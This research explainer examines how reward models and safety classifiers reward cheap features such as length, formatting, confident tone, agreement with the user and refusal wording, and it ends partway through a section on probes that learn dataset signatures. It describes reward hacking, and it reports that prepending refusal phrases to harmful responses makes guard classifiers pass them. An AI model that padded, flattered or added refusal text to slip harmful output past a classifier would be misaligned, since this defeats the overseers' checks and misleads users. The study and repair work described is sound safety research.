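# Can safety classifiers and reward models be gamed through features that are cheap to produce?

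## What are safety classifiers and reward models, and when is a feature cheap?

Safety classifiers and reward models are both *scorers*, which are machine-learning models used to judge text. A safety classifier labels a prompt or a response as harmful or harmless. A reward model gives a response a number that estimates how good people would find it. Developers of large language models depend on both because their systems produce far more text than anyone can read, and a single training run can require judgments on hundreds of thousands of responses.

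A scorer learns from examples, so it can pick up patterns in them that nobody meant to teach. If the better answers in the training data are mostly the longer ones, a scorer can reach good accuracy partly by tracking length. Someone who wants a high score can then make an answer longer without improving its substance, and a language model in training can drift toward doing the same. The damage depends on how much weight the scorer gives to length and how easy it is to add.

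### The kinds of scorer

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number. Developers usually build it from an existing language model by adding a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a score, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. They use the score to rank responses or steer training. For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, some variants are trained on correctness labels. An outcome reward model estimates whether a solution will end in a correct answer, and a process reward model grades each step.

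A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade responses. It takes in instructions, the prompt and one or two responses, sometimes with a reference answer or a rubric (a written list of criteria), and gives a grade or picks the better response. Developers use judges to run benchmarks and to produce preference data without human annotators. The judge prompt of MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark, includes instructions to ignore the length of the responses, their order and the names of the assistants, so its designers evidently expected these to affect the judgment. A judge's false acceptance rate measures how often it rewards wrong responses.

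A safety classifier, or guard model, takes a prompt, a response or both and outputs a label, usually by estimating a probability of harm that the operator compares with a threshold. It learns from individually labelled texts rather than from pairs. Operators place it before a language model to stop harmful requests, or after it to stop harmful answers. Developers also use it to filter training data and grade safety tests. Its two possible errors are missed harm, when it passes harmful text as harmless, and false alarms, when it flags harmless text. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

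As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input instead of the words. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability, for instance that the request is harmful. The language model computes the activations anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra compute.

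### How a reward model learns from pairs

Annotators, or a language model standing in for them, see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The usual way to turn such marks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their strengths:

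P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that the annotators made become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising, on average over all pairs, the quantity

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If both responses have the same score, the formula gives even odds and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if the rejected one does. Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the odds nor the loss, so a reward of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards.

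This loss does not take into account why the annotator chose a response. The chosen response need not even be correct, since the annotator only judged it better than the alternative shown. Rewarding any property that separates chosen from rejected responses often enough will lower the loss, whether that property is accuracy or the number of bullet points. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, similarly draw on existing theory to argue that many reward functions explain the same set of comparisons equally well, and that collecting more comparisons does not determine which function is right.

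### From a score to a trained model

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The language model's weights don't change, so the method can only select behaviour that the language model already sometimes shows.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes a language model's weights. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. One such optimiser, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several responses to the same prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's spread. It then makes responses that scored above the average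 more likely and those below it less likely.

That division can turn a small difference in scores into a large training signal. For example, four equally good responses might score 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.2, where the last scores higher only because of its formatting. After the subtraction and the division, the formatted response gets +1.7 and the others get −0.6. A gap of 10 points instead of 0.2 would produce the same values. When the responses in a group are equally good, a slight scoring bias toward a surface feature supplies the entire training signal.

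To keep the policy from chasing the score without limit, developers subtract a penalty for the distance it has travelled from its starting point. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The objective becomes

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

and the factor β sets the strength of the restraint. The ideal solution has a known form: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). With β at 1, an advantage of one point multiplies the odds of a response by 2.7. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. A response that the starting model would never have written stays at zero however high its reward. The penalty restricts how far the policy moves and has no bearing on direction, so a point earned through accuracy and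 a point earned through padding count alike.

Best-of-n selection also has a KL distance, though nobody imposes it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the known upper bound, log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 4.5 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm) when n is 256. Selection during use is therefore also a form of optimisation, and it has the same weakness. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists cases from both training and use. In one case that involved no training, a model repeatedly revised its output based on the verdicts of an evaluating model, and the evaluation score could keep rising while the true quality of the text fell.

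### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score that a scorer gives, and the true reward is what its designers wanted it to measure. The difficulty of improving the true reward by optimising a proxy is old, but Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) first defined it formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders.

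Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1, and a robot that cleans the other two rooms gets 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, this reversal can't happen. But Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can also choose at random between courses of action, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant and therefore useless.

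Under the theorem, a single reversed pair anywhere among all possible policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training never comes near that pair. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more narrowly. In that paper, a proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

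By that standard, a policy can gain much of its proxy reward without a matching gain in true quality and still not count as hacking. Wang and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning and found that the proxy reward rose steadily, while the "gold" reward, an average of two larger reward models that stood in for true quality, rose at first and then levelled off. Between 41% and 66% of the final proxy gain had no matching gain in gold reward. *Correlated Proxies* would not class these policies as hacking, because they still finished above their starting point. The looser term *over-optimisation* fits these runs better, since it refers to the stage at which further optimisation raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls.

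### Shortcuts, random errors and badly chosen goals

The idea of a shortcut comes from image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together failures that researchers had treated separately. One network recognised cows well on grass but failed to recognise them on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans largely by identifying which hospital had made the scan and using that hospital's rate of the disease.

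In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network performed very well on new pictures of the same sort but fell to chance when the shapes changed places, because it had learned to classify them by position. Rules based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the training pictures, so no test on pictures from the same source could have shown which rule the network had learned. For a scorer, then, a shortcut is a learned reliance on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it.

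Training can settle on the feature rather than the substance partly because of how the loss behaves. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, explain that once a classifier can use the easy feature to fit most examples confidently, the loss on those examples flattens, leaving little gradient to push it towards anything deeper. They report an example from CivilComments, a benchmark of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where a classifier trained in the standard way was right on 90.6% of comments overall but 53.3% in the group where it did worst.

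Random errors make a scorer rate some texts too high and others too low, with no pattern to exploit. Picking the highest of 256 scores still favours texts with lucky errors, so the winning score tends to be too high, but a lucky error on one prompt doesn't show how to score well on the next. In the taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues, a model overfits when it memorises peculiarities of its training examples, which can be detected by testing it on fresh data from the same source. A model that relies on a shortcut still does well on that test, and the shortcut can be exploited repeatedly.

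A shortcut is also different from a badly specified goal. If the guide for annotators favours long answers, a scorer that rewards length reproduces their labels faithfully, and the guide is at fault. A counterfactual pair, two versions of a text that differ as far as possible in only one feature, helps to distinguish the two cases. If lengthening answers without adding content consistently raises the score over many such pairs, the scorer has a shortcut when the two versions are equal under the guide, but the goal needs correcting when the guide favours the longer version.

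Preference data blurs this distinction because annotators have tastes that labelling guides don't mention. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* identifies a preference for responses that agree with the reader as one bias that often falls outside the labelling criteria. A reward model that learns this bias reflects its annotators' preferences accurately but misjudges quality.

Developers test a scorer on a fixed set of texts, its audit distribution. A policy trained against that scorer writes different texts, the policy-induced distribution, in which the feature the scorer favours may appear in almost every text and may no longer correlate with quality. Accuracy on the audit distribution is therefore weak evidence of how well the scorer performs on the policy's texts.

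### What makes a feature cheap

A cheap feature is a property of text that takes little effort to produce and raises the score without changing what the score is meant to measure. Lamparth and colleagues state the second condition more strictly, calling a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all other features are fixed. Length often qualifies only in part, because a thorough answer needs more words than a careless one. The problem is extra words that add nothing to the answer.

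*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) distinguishes gaming, which changes a score without changing true quality, from improvement, which raises the score by raising quality. Suppose a software company screens applicants by their open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more to pass the screen have improved. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, the same effort is gaming. The applicants' behaviour looks the same in both cases, and the difference is whether contributing causes them to become better engineers. Miller and colleagues add that even a feature with no causal effect on quality can encourage improvement, if the easiest way to obtain it is to improve real quality.

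Cost therefore decides a great deal, and a small example with invented numbers shows how. Let the score be

score = 2 × quality + 1 × feature

and let a unit of quality cost 4 and a unit of the feature 0.1. The scorer gives quality twice the weight, which sounds like a sensible design. But effort on quality earns 2/4 = 0.5 points per unit of cost, while effort on the feature earns 1/0.1 = 10. With 8 units of effort to spend, an agent who cares only about the score can gain 4 points through quality or 80 through the feature, and will put everything into the feature. To reverse the choice, the designer would have to cut the feature's weight from 1 to below 0.05, or make the feature more than twenty times as costly to produce. A scorer that is nearly free of the shortcut may still not be free enough.

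The example is a simplified case of a model in Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, in which a student divides effort between studying and cheating. They note that a fixed budget and a price per unit of effort lead to equivalent behaviour, so the choice of 8 units matters little. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to language models, remarking that "formatting is cheap; factual accuracy is expensive". They prove that an idealised agent with limited resources will tend to neglect whatever its evaluation does not cover, and that some aspects of quality can receive no effort at all. They also propose an index for predicting which aspects will suffer, which compares the weight the scorer gives each aspect with the weight its designers would have given. The ranking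 they derive from it assumes equal production costs, whereas the costs in the example above differ by a factor of forty, and they concede that unequal costs can change the ranking.

Real features can rarely raise the score without limit, and a limit changes the harm. Suppose the feature can add at most 3 points. The agent gets those points with 0.3 units of effort and has 7.7 left for quality, so quality hardly falls. But the ranking of answers becomes less accurate. An answer with quality 1.6 and the full feature scores 6.2, so it ranks above a plain answer with quality 3, which scores 6.

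For a person, the difficulty of producing a feature is the time and effort it takes. For a policy, it depends on how far the policy must move from its starting model and how likely it is to come across the behaviour at all. If the starting model uses a bulleted list in one response out of five, a policy that always uses one is 1.6 nats away (the natural logarithm of 5). If the model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always solves it is 6.9 nats away, which is beyond the 4.5 that best-of-256 selection can reach. A group of eight sampled responses will contain at least one bulleted list 83% of the time but a correct solution less than 1% of the time, and an optimiser that learns by comparing responses within the group can only reinforce behaviour that appears in that group.

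## Which cheap features do reward models reward, and why?

In tests, reward models repeatedly give higher scores for the same few easily produced features: length, list formatting, technical vocabulary, a confident tone and agreement with the user. The models learn to reward these features from preference data, where the better response often has them.

### Small imbalances in the data

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such imbalances in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a public preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. They had chosen responses full of jargon over responses without it 54.4% of the time.

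These preferences are modest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that detected only the list would reproduce the 65.5% by scoring the response with the list 0.64 points higher, because log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64. A clear difference in quality would normally outweigh that. But when two responses are equally good, the 0.64 points decide the comparison, so a feature that annotators favoured in about two-thirds of cases can win almost every matched comparison. The rescaling in GRPO then gives this small lead a similar effect on training to a large one.

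In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of a reward model called FsfairX with those in the 700,000 pairs of responses used to train it. Bold text appeared in 2.4% of the preferred responses and 1.7% of the others. When the researchers took 200 responses with bold text and removed only the bold, the bold version scored higher than the plain one 95.5% of the time. Emojis appeared in 0.49% of the preferred responses and 0.61% of the others, and the version with emojis scored higher only 15% of the time.

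That match could be a coincidence, but a second experiment gives stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues deleted every example containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. They then retrained it with a few extra pairs of responses that were identical except that the preferred one used bold text or a list. Responses with lists won 51% of the test comparisons without the extra pairs, 71.5% when the extra pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the win rate from 57.5% to 88%.

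So few pairs are probably enough because the responses in each pair differ in only one way, and the loss can fall only if the reward model rewards that difference. In an ordinary pair, dozens of differences could explain the annotator's choice, so the same number of natural examples would have a weaker effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily a dataset can be contaminated than of how much bias an ordinary imbalance produces. No bold text remained in the training data, so the 57.5% for bold text may reflect a bias in the language model from which the reward model started, though with 200 pairs it is only about two standard errors from an even split.

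### What annotators like

Some imbalances reflect the annotators' own tastes. Zhang and colleagues analyzed about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. The preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the preferred responses and 31.7% of the others, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%. The gaps were wider where GPT-4 was the annotator. In data from AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares responses, 42.8% of the preferred responses had bold text, compared with 16.8% of the others.

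Counts like these cannot show whether annotators prefer length and formatting for their own sake, because annotators who care only about substance would produce the same gaps if better models also write longer and more heavily formatted answers. The matched pairs rule out that explanation for GPT-4 Turbo, which chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with a list 76% of the time and the version with a link 87% of the time.

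How developers ask annotators to judge responses may matter too. GPT-4 also labelled the UltraFeedback dataset, but it rated instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the ratings were then averaged. The gap in bold text is smaller there, at 3.2% against 2.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the separate ratings drew attention away from format. This is plausible but untested, and the gap may also be smaller because the responses came from other models and used little bold text to begin with.

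### When the policy supplies the data

A reward model can also learn to reward a feature that its annotators dislike. Developers often build preference data from the responses of the model they are about to train. If a feature appears mainly in that model's good responses, it will also appear mainly in the responses that annotators choose.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) constructed an extreme case. They trained a language model so that, whenever a prompt contained a certain common phrase, it gave either a good answer containing the word "AI" or a poor answer without it, about equally often. The model answered 5,120 prompts four times each. GPT-4.1 ranked each prompt's four answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers in a pair. Only the chosen answer contained "AI" in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the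 rejected one did in 0.1%. Human annotators who followed the same procedure produced a similar split, 36.1% against 1.3%.

When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the version with the keyword higher in 76.9% of matched pairs, with an average reward of 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without it. The rankings recorded which answer was better but not why. When Hahm and colleagues then trained the language model against this reward model, the share of its answers with the keyword rose from 19% to 100%.

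The size of the effect depended on how closely the keyword was linked to quality. Answers with the keyword still dominated the chosen side, by 22.6% to 0.7%, when they were only slightly better. The bias did not grow when answers with and without the keyword were about equally good.

A feature that spreads during optimisation doesn't prove that the reward model has a shortcut, because the policy may produce the feature and quality together. Hahm and colleagues also ran best-of-n selection with four independent reward models, all of which scored answers with the keyword lower than matched answers without it. The keyword still became more common as n grew, because the good answers tended to contain it. Hahm and colleagues built this link into the experiment, and they leave open whether ordinary training creates links strong enough to matter.

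### Why the comparisons don't settle the matter

The keyword pairs are a clear example of how many reward functions can fit the same comparisons. When only one response in a pair contained the keyword, a reward for accuracy, a reward for the keyword and a mixture of the two would almost always have ranked the two responses the same way.

The features a reward model rewards must then depend partly on something other than the labels. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models that share a training pipeline but start from different language models. Two of them have 8 billion parameters each, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. On school mathematics questions that each could otherwise answer, the Llama-based model gave the highest score to a wrong answer suggested by the user 51% of the time. The Qwen-based model did so 25% of the time, a difference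 that a developer could not have predicted from the preference data alone.

### Five features tested one at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues built counterfactual pairs for length, structure (lists), jargon, sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite a response to exaggerate the feature. For jargon, a plain remark that exercise keeps blood pressure healthy became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both would contain any traces of machine rewriting.

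Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data, scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair by majority vote. Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is how often the reward model scores the exaggerated version higher, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. The measures can differ because a reward model and the human majority may each favour flattery half the time but on different pairs.

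The reward models preferred the exaggerated version 89.5% of the time for structure and 60.1% for length. Averaged over all five features, they contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they did so on more than 50%, which is worse than chance. They disagreed with people least on structure, at around 15%, because people liked the lists too. The reward models favoured sycophancy about as often as people did, but still disagreed with them on roughly 40% of the pairs.

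Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices. The average correlation was −0.12 for people, who slightly disfavored the features, and +0.36 for a reward model, which moderately favored them. These numbers are directly comparable because they come from the same rewritten pairs. But the averages cover features as different as lists and vagueness, so they are a poor guide to any one feature.

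Three commercial language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also departed from human choices, but on different features. They chose the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, and they differed most from people on length and vagueness.

With 100 pairs per feature, each percentage has a margin of error of up to ten points, far smaller than the gap between 15% for structure and over 50% for jargon. The questions were also all in English and had no follow-up, so the results may understate sycophancy, which can build up over a conversation.

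### Length, hedging and agreement in five reward models

The reward models in that study date from 2024, and developers have since tried to remove such biases through training. Fein and colleagues examined five reward models. Four were recent and near the top of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model ranks a good response above worse ones. Three of these four come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth model, from 2023, uses DeBERTa, an older and smaller kind of language model.

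They tested length using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and from these attempts they took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then wrote a longer version of the correct solution without changing the answer, which raised the average to 477 words. They counted how often each correct version scored higher than the incorrect solution. If length has no improper influence, the two rates should be equal.

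The table gives these rates and two other results from the same study. The hedging penalty is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct answer opens with an expression of doubt. The last column shows how often the reward model favored a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Hedging penalty | Sides with user's wrong answer |
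|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% |

The older model shows the familiar bias toward long responses. It could not tell right from wrong when the solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7% accuracy on verbose solutions almost certainly reflects their length. The four newer models are biased against long responses. AllenAI-Llama-8B ranked the correct solution first 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% of the time when it was wordy. Fein and colleagues point out that the developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and conclude that such curation can overcorrect. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the long versions,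 so the newer models may be partly penalizing rambling or errors introduced during rewriting.

The direction of a length bias evidently depends on the reward model and the task, so it is no longer safe to assume that reward models score long answers higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured a 60.1% preference for verbose answers, which seems to conflict with the result above, but their reward models were trained on an earlier version of the Skywork data and their questions were general ones from Chatbot Arena.

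Hedging gave a more uniform result. Fein and colleagues put a short phrase expressing doubt in front of answers from four question sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. By their standard, a reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a confident wrong one last. Adding doubt to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the mathematics set, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, the confident one usually scored higher in 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set.

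A related test added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which level scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model would favour high confidence where it could identify the right answer and low confidence where it could not. The correlation between the favoured confidence level and the model's ability to identify the right answer ranged from zero to 0.35. A confident tone is one of the easiest features for a policy to produce, since it only has to leave out a few words.

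To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. They then added a sentence in which the user proposed an answer. When that answer was wrong, the reward models favoured it between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time. This is a harsher test than the flattering rewrites of Bharadwaj and colleagues, because the answer that agrees with the user is known to be wrong. But a blanket penalty on agreement would also do damage in cases where the user is right. When the user proposed the correct answer, AllenAI-Llama-8B favoured it 99.6% of the time.

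### Answer order and familiar styles

Two further biases have less to do with how a response reads. Fein and colleagues varied the position of the correct answer among the options listed in the question, and found that the reward models' accuracy changed with it. For multiple-choice questions with four options, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions ranged from 0.8 percentage points (Skywork-Llama-8B on a test of academic knowledge) to 27.7 (DeBERTa on mathematics). When the options appeared in running text, DeBERTa did better if the correct one came last, while the newer models generally did better if it came first. Skywork-Llama-8B had a gap of 24 points on mathematics but none on a mixed set of reasoning tasks. A policy trained against such a reward model could gain a little reward, without extra effort, by choosing the first option whenever it was unsure.

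The other bias is for or against text that resembles the writing of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how probable a response was, per byte, according to one language model and subtracted the median over nine others. A positive result means that the response is more typical of that model than of the others. They then correlated this number with the reward for 4,800 responses. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received higher rewards from all five reward models, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. The Skywork models tended to give lower rewards to text typical of the older Llama 2.

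This evidence is weaker than the rest because the test did not hold quality fixed. Text that resembles a capable model's output may be better text. Fein and colleagues may be right to interpret the correlations as contamination by style, but to show it they would need to compare responses of equal quality in different styles. Style and sycophancy are also harder to isolate in the reward models' activations than length, hedging and answer order, which projection can largely remove.

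Even meaningless text can get a high score. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2 scored some gibberish well above reference answers written by GPT-5.

### Is length part of quality?

One could reasonably object to calling any of these features spurious. A longer answer may explain more, and a list may be easier to follow, so a reward model that scores such answers higher could be measuring quality correctly.

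The evidence partly supports this for lists. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people and reward models agreed more on structure than on any other feature. People also preferred structure more strongly in the rewritten pairs, where little else differed, than in the ordinary training data. To that extent, a reward model that favours lists has learned what its annotators wanted, and any fault is in the goal. *From Lists to Emojis* grants that some format preferences may be real human preferences but argues that they still cause problems. Because formatting is so much easier to change than content, training will exaggerate even a preference that was reasonable in moderation.

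Length is harder to judge, because simple correlations mislead. On RewardBench 2, rewards rose with length for all five models that Fein and colleagues tested, including the four that penalised wordy mathematics. Longer responses on that benchmark may be better on the whole. Some prompts also draw responses that are both longer and more highly scored, but this difference between prompts does not affect training, because rewards are comparable only within a prompt. In a further experiment with 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value when all the responses were pooled, but only 0.10 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the apparent bias therefore came from differences between prompts.

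The mathematics test holds correctness fixed, so its results can be interpreted without deciding whether long solutions are better than short ones. Readers who value explanation would rank the wordy correct solution above the wrong one at least as often as the concise version, and even readers who value brevity should prefer it to a wrong answer. The drop from 81.2% to 56.2% is therefore an error on either view. The rise in DeBERTa's accuracy is less conclusive evidence of a fault, but its chance-level performance on the concise solutions suggests that it would reward a long wrong solution just as readily.

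The same reasoning applies to hedging. People may reasonably disagree about whether hedging makes a correct answer better or worse, but not about whether a confident false answer should score higher than a hedged correct one.

This method needs questions with answers that someone can check. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing. They cite Hu and colleagues (2025), who split the effect of length into how desirable a response is and how much information it contains. These are closer to what readers care about than a word count, but someone still has to decide which information is worth having. Readers of an essay or a letter of advice may disagree about whether a passage is padding or explanation, and no answer key can determine which of them the reward model should follow.

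## Which cheap features do safety classifiers rely on?

Shortcuts are easier to demonstrate in safety classifiers than in reward models, because harmful instructions are still harmful when a polite refusal is added. The best documented shortcuts are refusal language, which makes harmful responses look safe, and alarming words, which make harmless prompts look dangerous. Classifiers also learn to recognize signs of which dataset a text came from, which inflates the accuracy that developers report.

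### Refusals as a sign of safety

To train a classifier of responses, developers need both harmful and harmless answers to dangerous prompts. They often get the harmless answers from safety-trained language models, which usually refuse, and the harmful ones from models without safety training, which usually comply.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited two widely used training datasets for safety classifiers. WildGuardMix has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Half of them (10,651) are refusals, all labeled harmless. In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. Labeling every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would match 89% of these labels in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train.

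The rule is wrong because a response can contain both a refusal and harmful content. But treating a refusal as proof of safety would not raise a classifier's loss on this part of WildGuardMix. The examples that contradict the rule are 2,294 harmless responses that don't refuse, and they can only teach the classifier to examine the content of responses without a refusal.

Feng and colleagues tested nine classifiers from six families on 282 harmful responses. They added a refusal expression to each response, kept the prompt and the harmful content fixed, and checked whether the verdict changed from harmful to harmless. They tried three expressions and counted a response if at least one changed the verdict. They used three sentences that weren't refusals as controls, since any added text might change a verdict. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses whose verdict changed and, for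 the seven classifiers the researchers repaired, the percentage after the repair.

| Classifier | Training data | Refusal added | Control text added | Refusal added, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | undisclosed | 18.1 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
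| Llama Guard 3-8B | undisclosed | 6.4 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | undisclosed | 8.9 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | undisclosed | 6.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2-8B | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 | not tested |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning-4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9 | 3.6 | not tested |

WildGuard's result is worse than it looks because it initially flagged only 67.4% of the harmful responses, so the refusals reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. On a second test set, 59.4% of the verdicts changed.

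The two Nemotron classifiers changed their verdicts only slightly more often than they did with control text. Their training data, Aegis2, includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that offer alternatives, explain the danger or redirect the conversation. These examples weaken the correlation between refusals and the harmless label, so a classifier trained on them may rely more on the content. This explanation fits the results but isn't proven, because the classifiers differ in more than their training data and Feng and colleagues did not train the same model on both kinds of dataset.

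The shortcut involves more than a few keywords. When Feng and colleagues tested parts of refusals on WildGuard, more complete refusals changed more verdicts, and a fragment that expressed no refusal changed none. WildGuard seems to respond to how fully the text expresses a refusal.

Five of the classifiers also separately label whether a response is a refusal. If an added refusal changed the harm label only because the classifier classified the whole response as a refusal, both labels should change together. When the harm label changed, the refusal label also changed in 18.6% to 65.5% of cases, depending on the classifier. In the remaining cases, the classifier still labelled the response as compliant but no longer as harmful.

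### Removing the shortcut from a trained classifier

The repair switches off parts of the finished classifier and leaves the training data unchanged. These models are built from attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, and neurons, which process it at each position. Feng and colleagues learned an on-off switch for every head and neuron. They used up to 300 cases in which a refusal had changed the verdict, plus 150 ordinary responses. They trained the switches to make the components left on reproduce the classifier's correct verdicts, and the switched-off components reproduce its mistaken ones when the switches were reversed. An extra loss term kept the switched-off group small. The researchers then permanently disabled that group, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the components.

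The average share of changed verdicts across seven classifiers fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. It also fell from 17.0% to 4.0% on BeaverTails, a dataset not used in the repair. The two GuardReasoner models, which output their reasoning before the verdict, still had the highest rates.

Feng and colleagues report that ordinary performance was broadly preserved. Their main measure, F1, combines recall (the share of harmful responses that a classifier flags) with precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful). On the first test set, average F1 barely changed, from 75.3% to 75.0%, but average recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%. Higher recall with a flat F1 generally means lower precision. Judging by the published figures, the smaller Llama Guard 3's precision fell from about 70% to 56%. Part of the apparent repair may therefore come from the classifiers labeling more text as harmful in general.

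The repair reduced average recall on real refusals only slightly, from 98.9% to 96.9%. When Feng and colleagues tried a cruder version that disabled only neurons in WildGuard, refusals no longer changed any verdicts in the main test, but the classifier caught just 30.1% of harmful responses. The lack of changed verdicts is therefore partly an artefact, since a classifier that flags so few responses makes few correct detections for a refusal to overturn.

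### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Prompt classifiers can learn to recognise where a text came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts. These included harmful requests, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and instructions hidden in emails or other material that a model processes. The data consisted of about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts were malicious.

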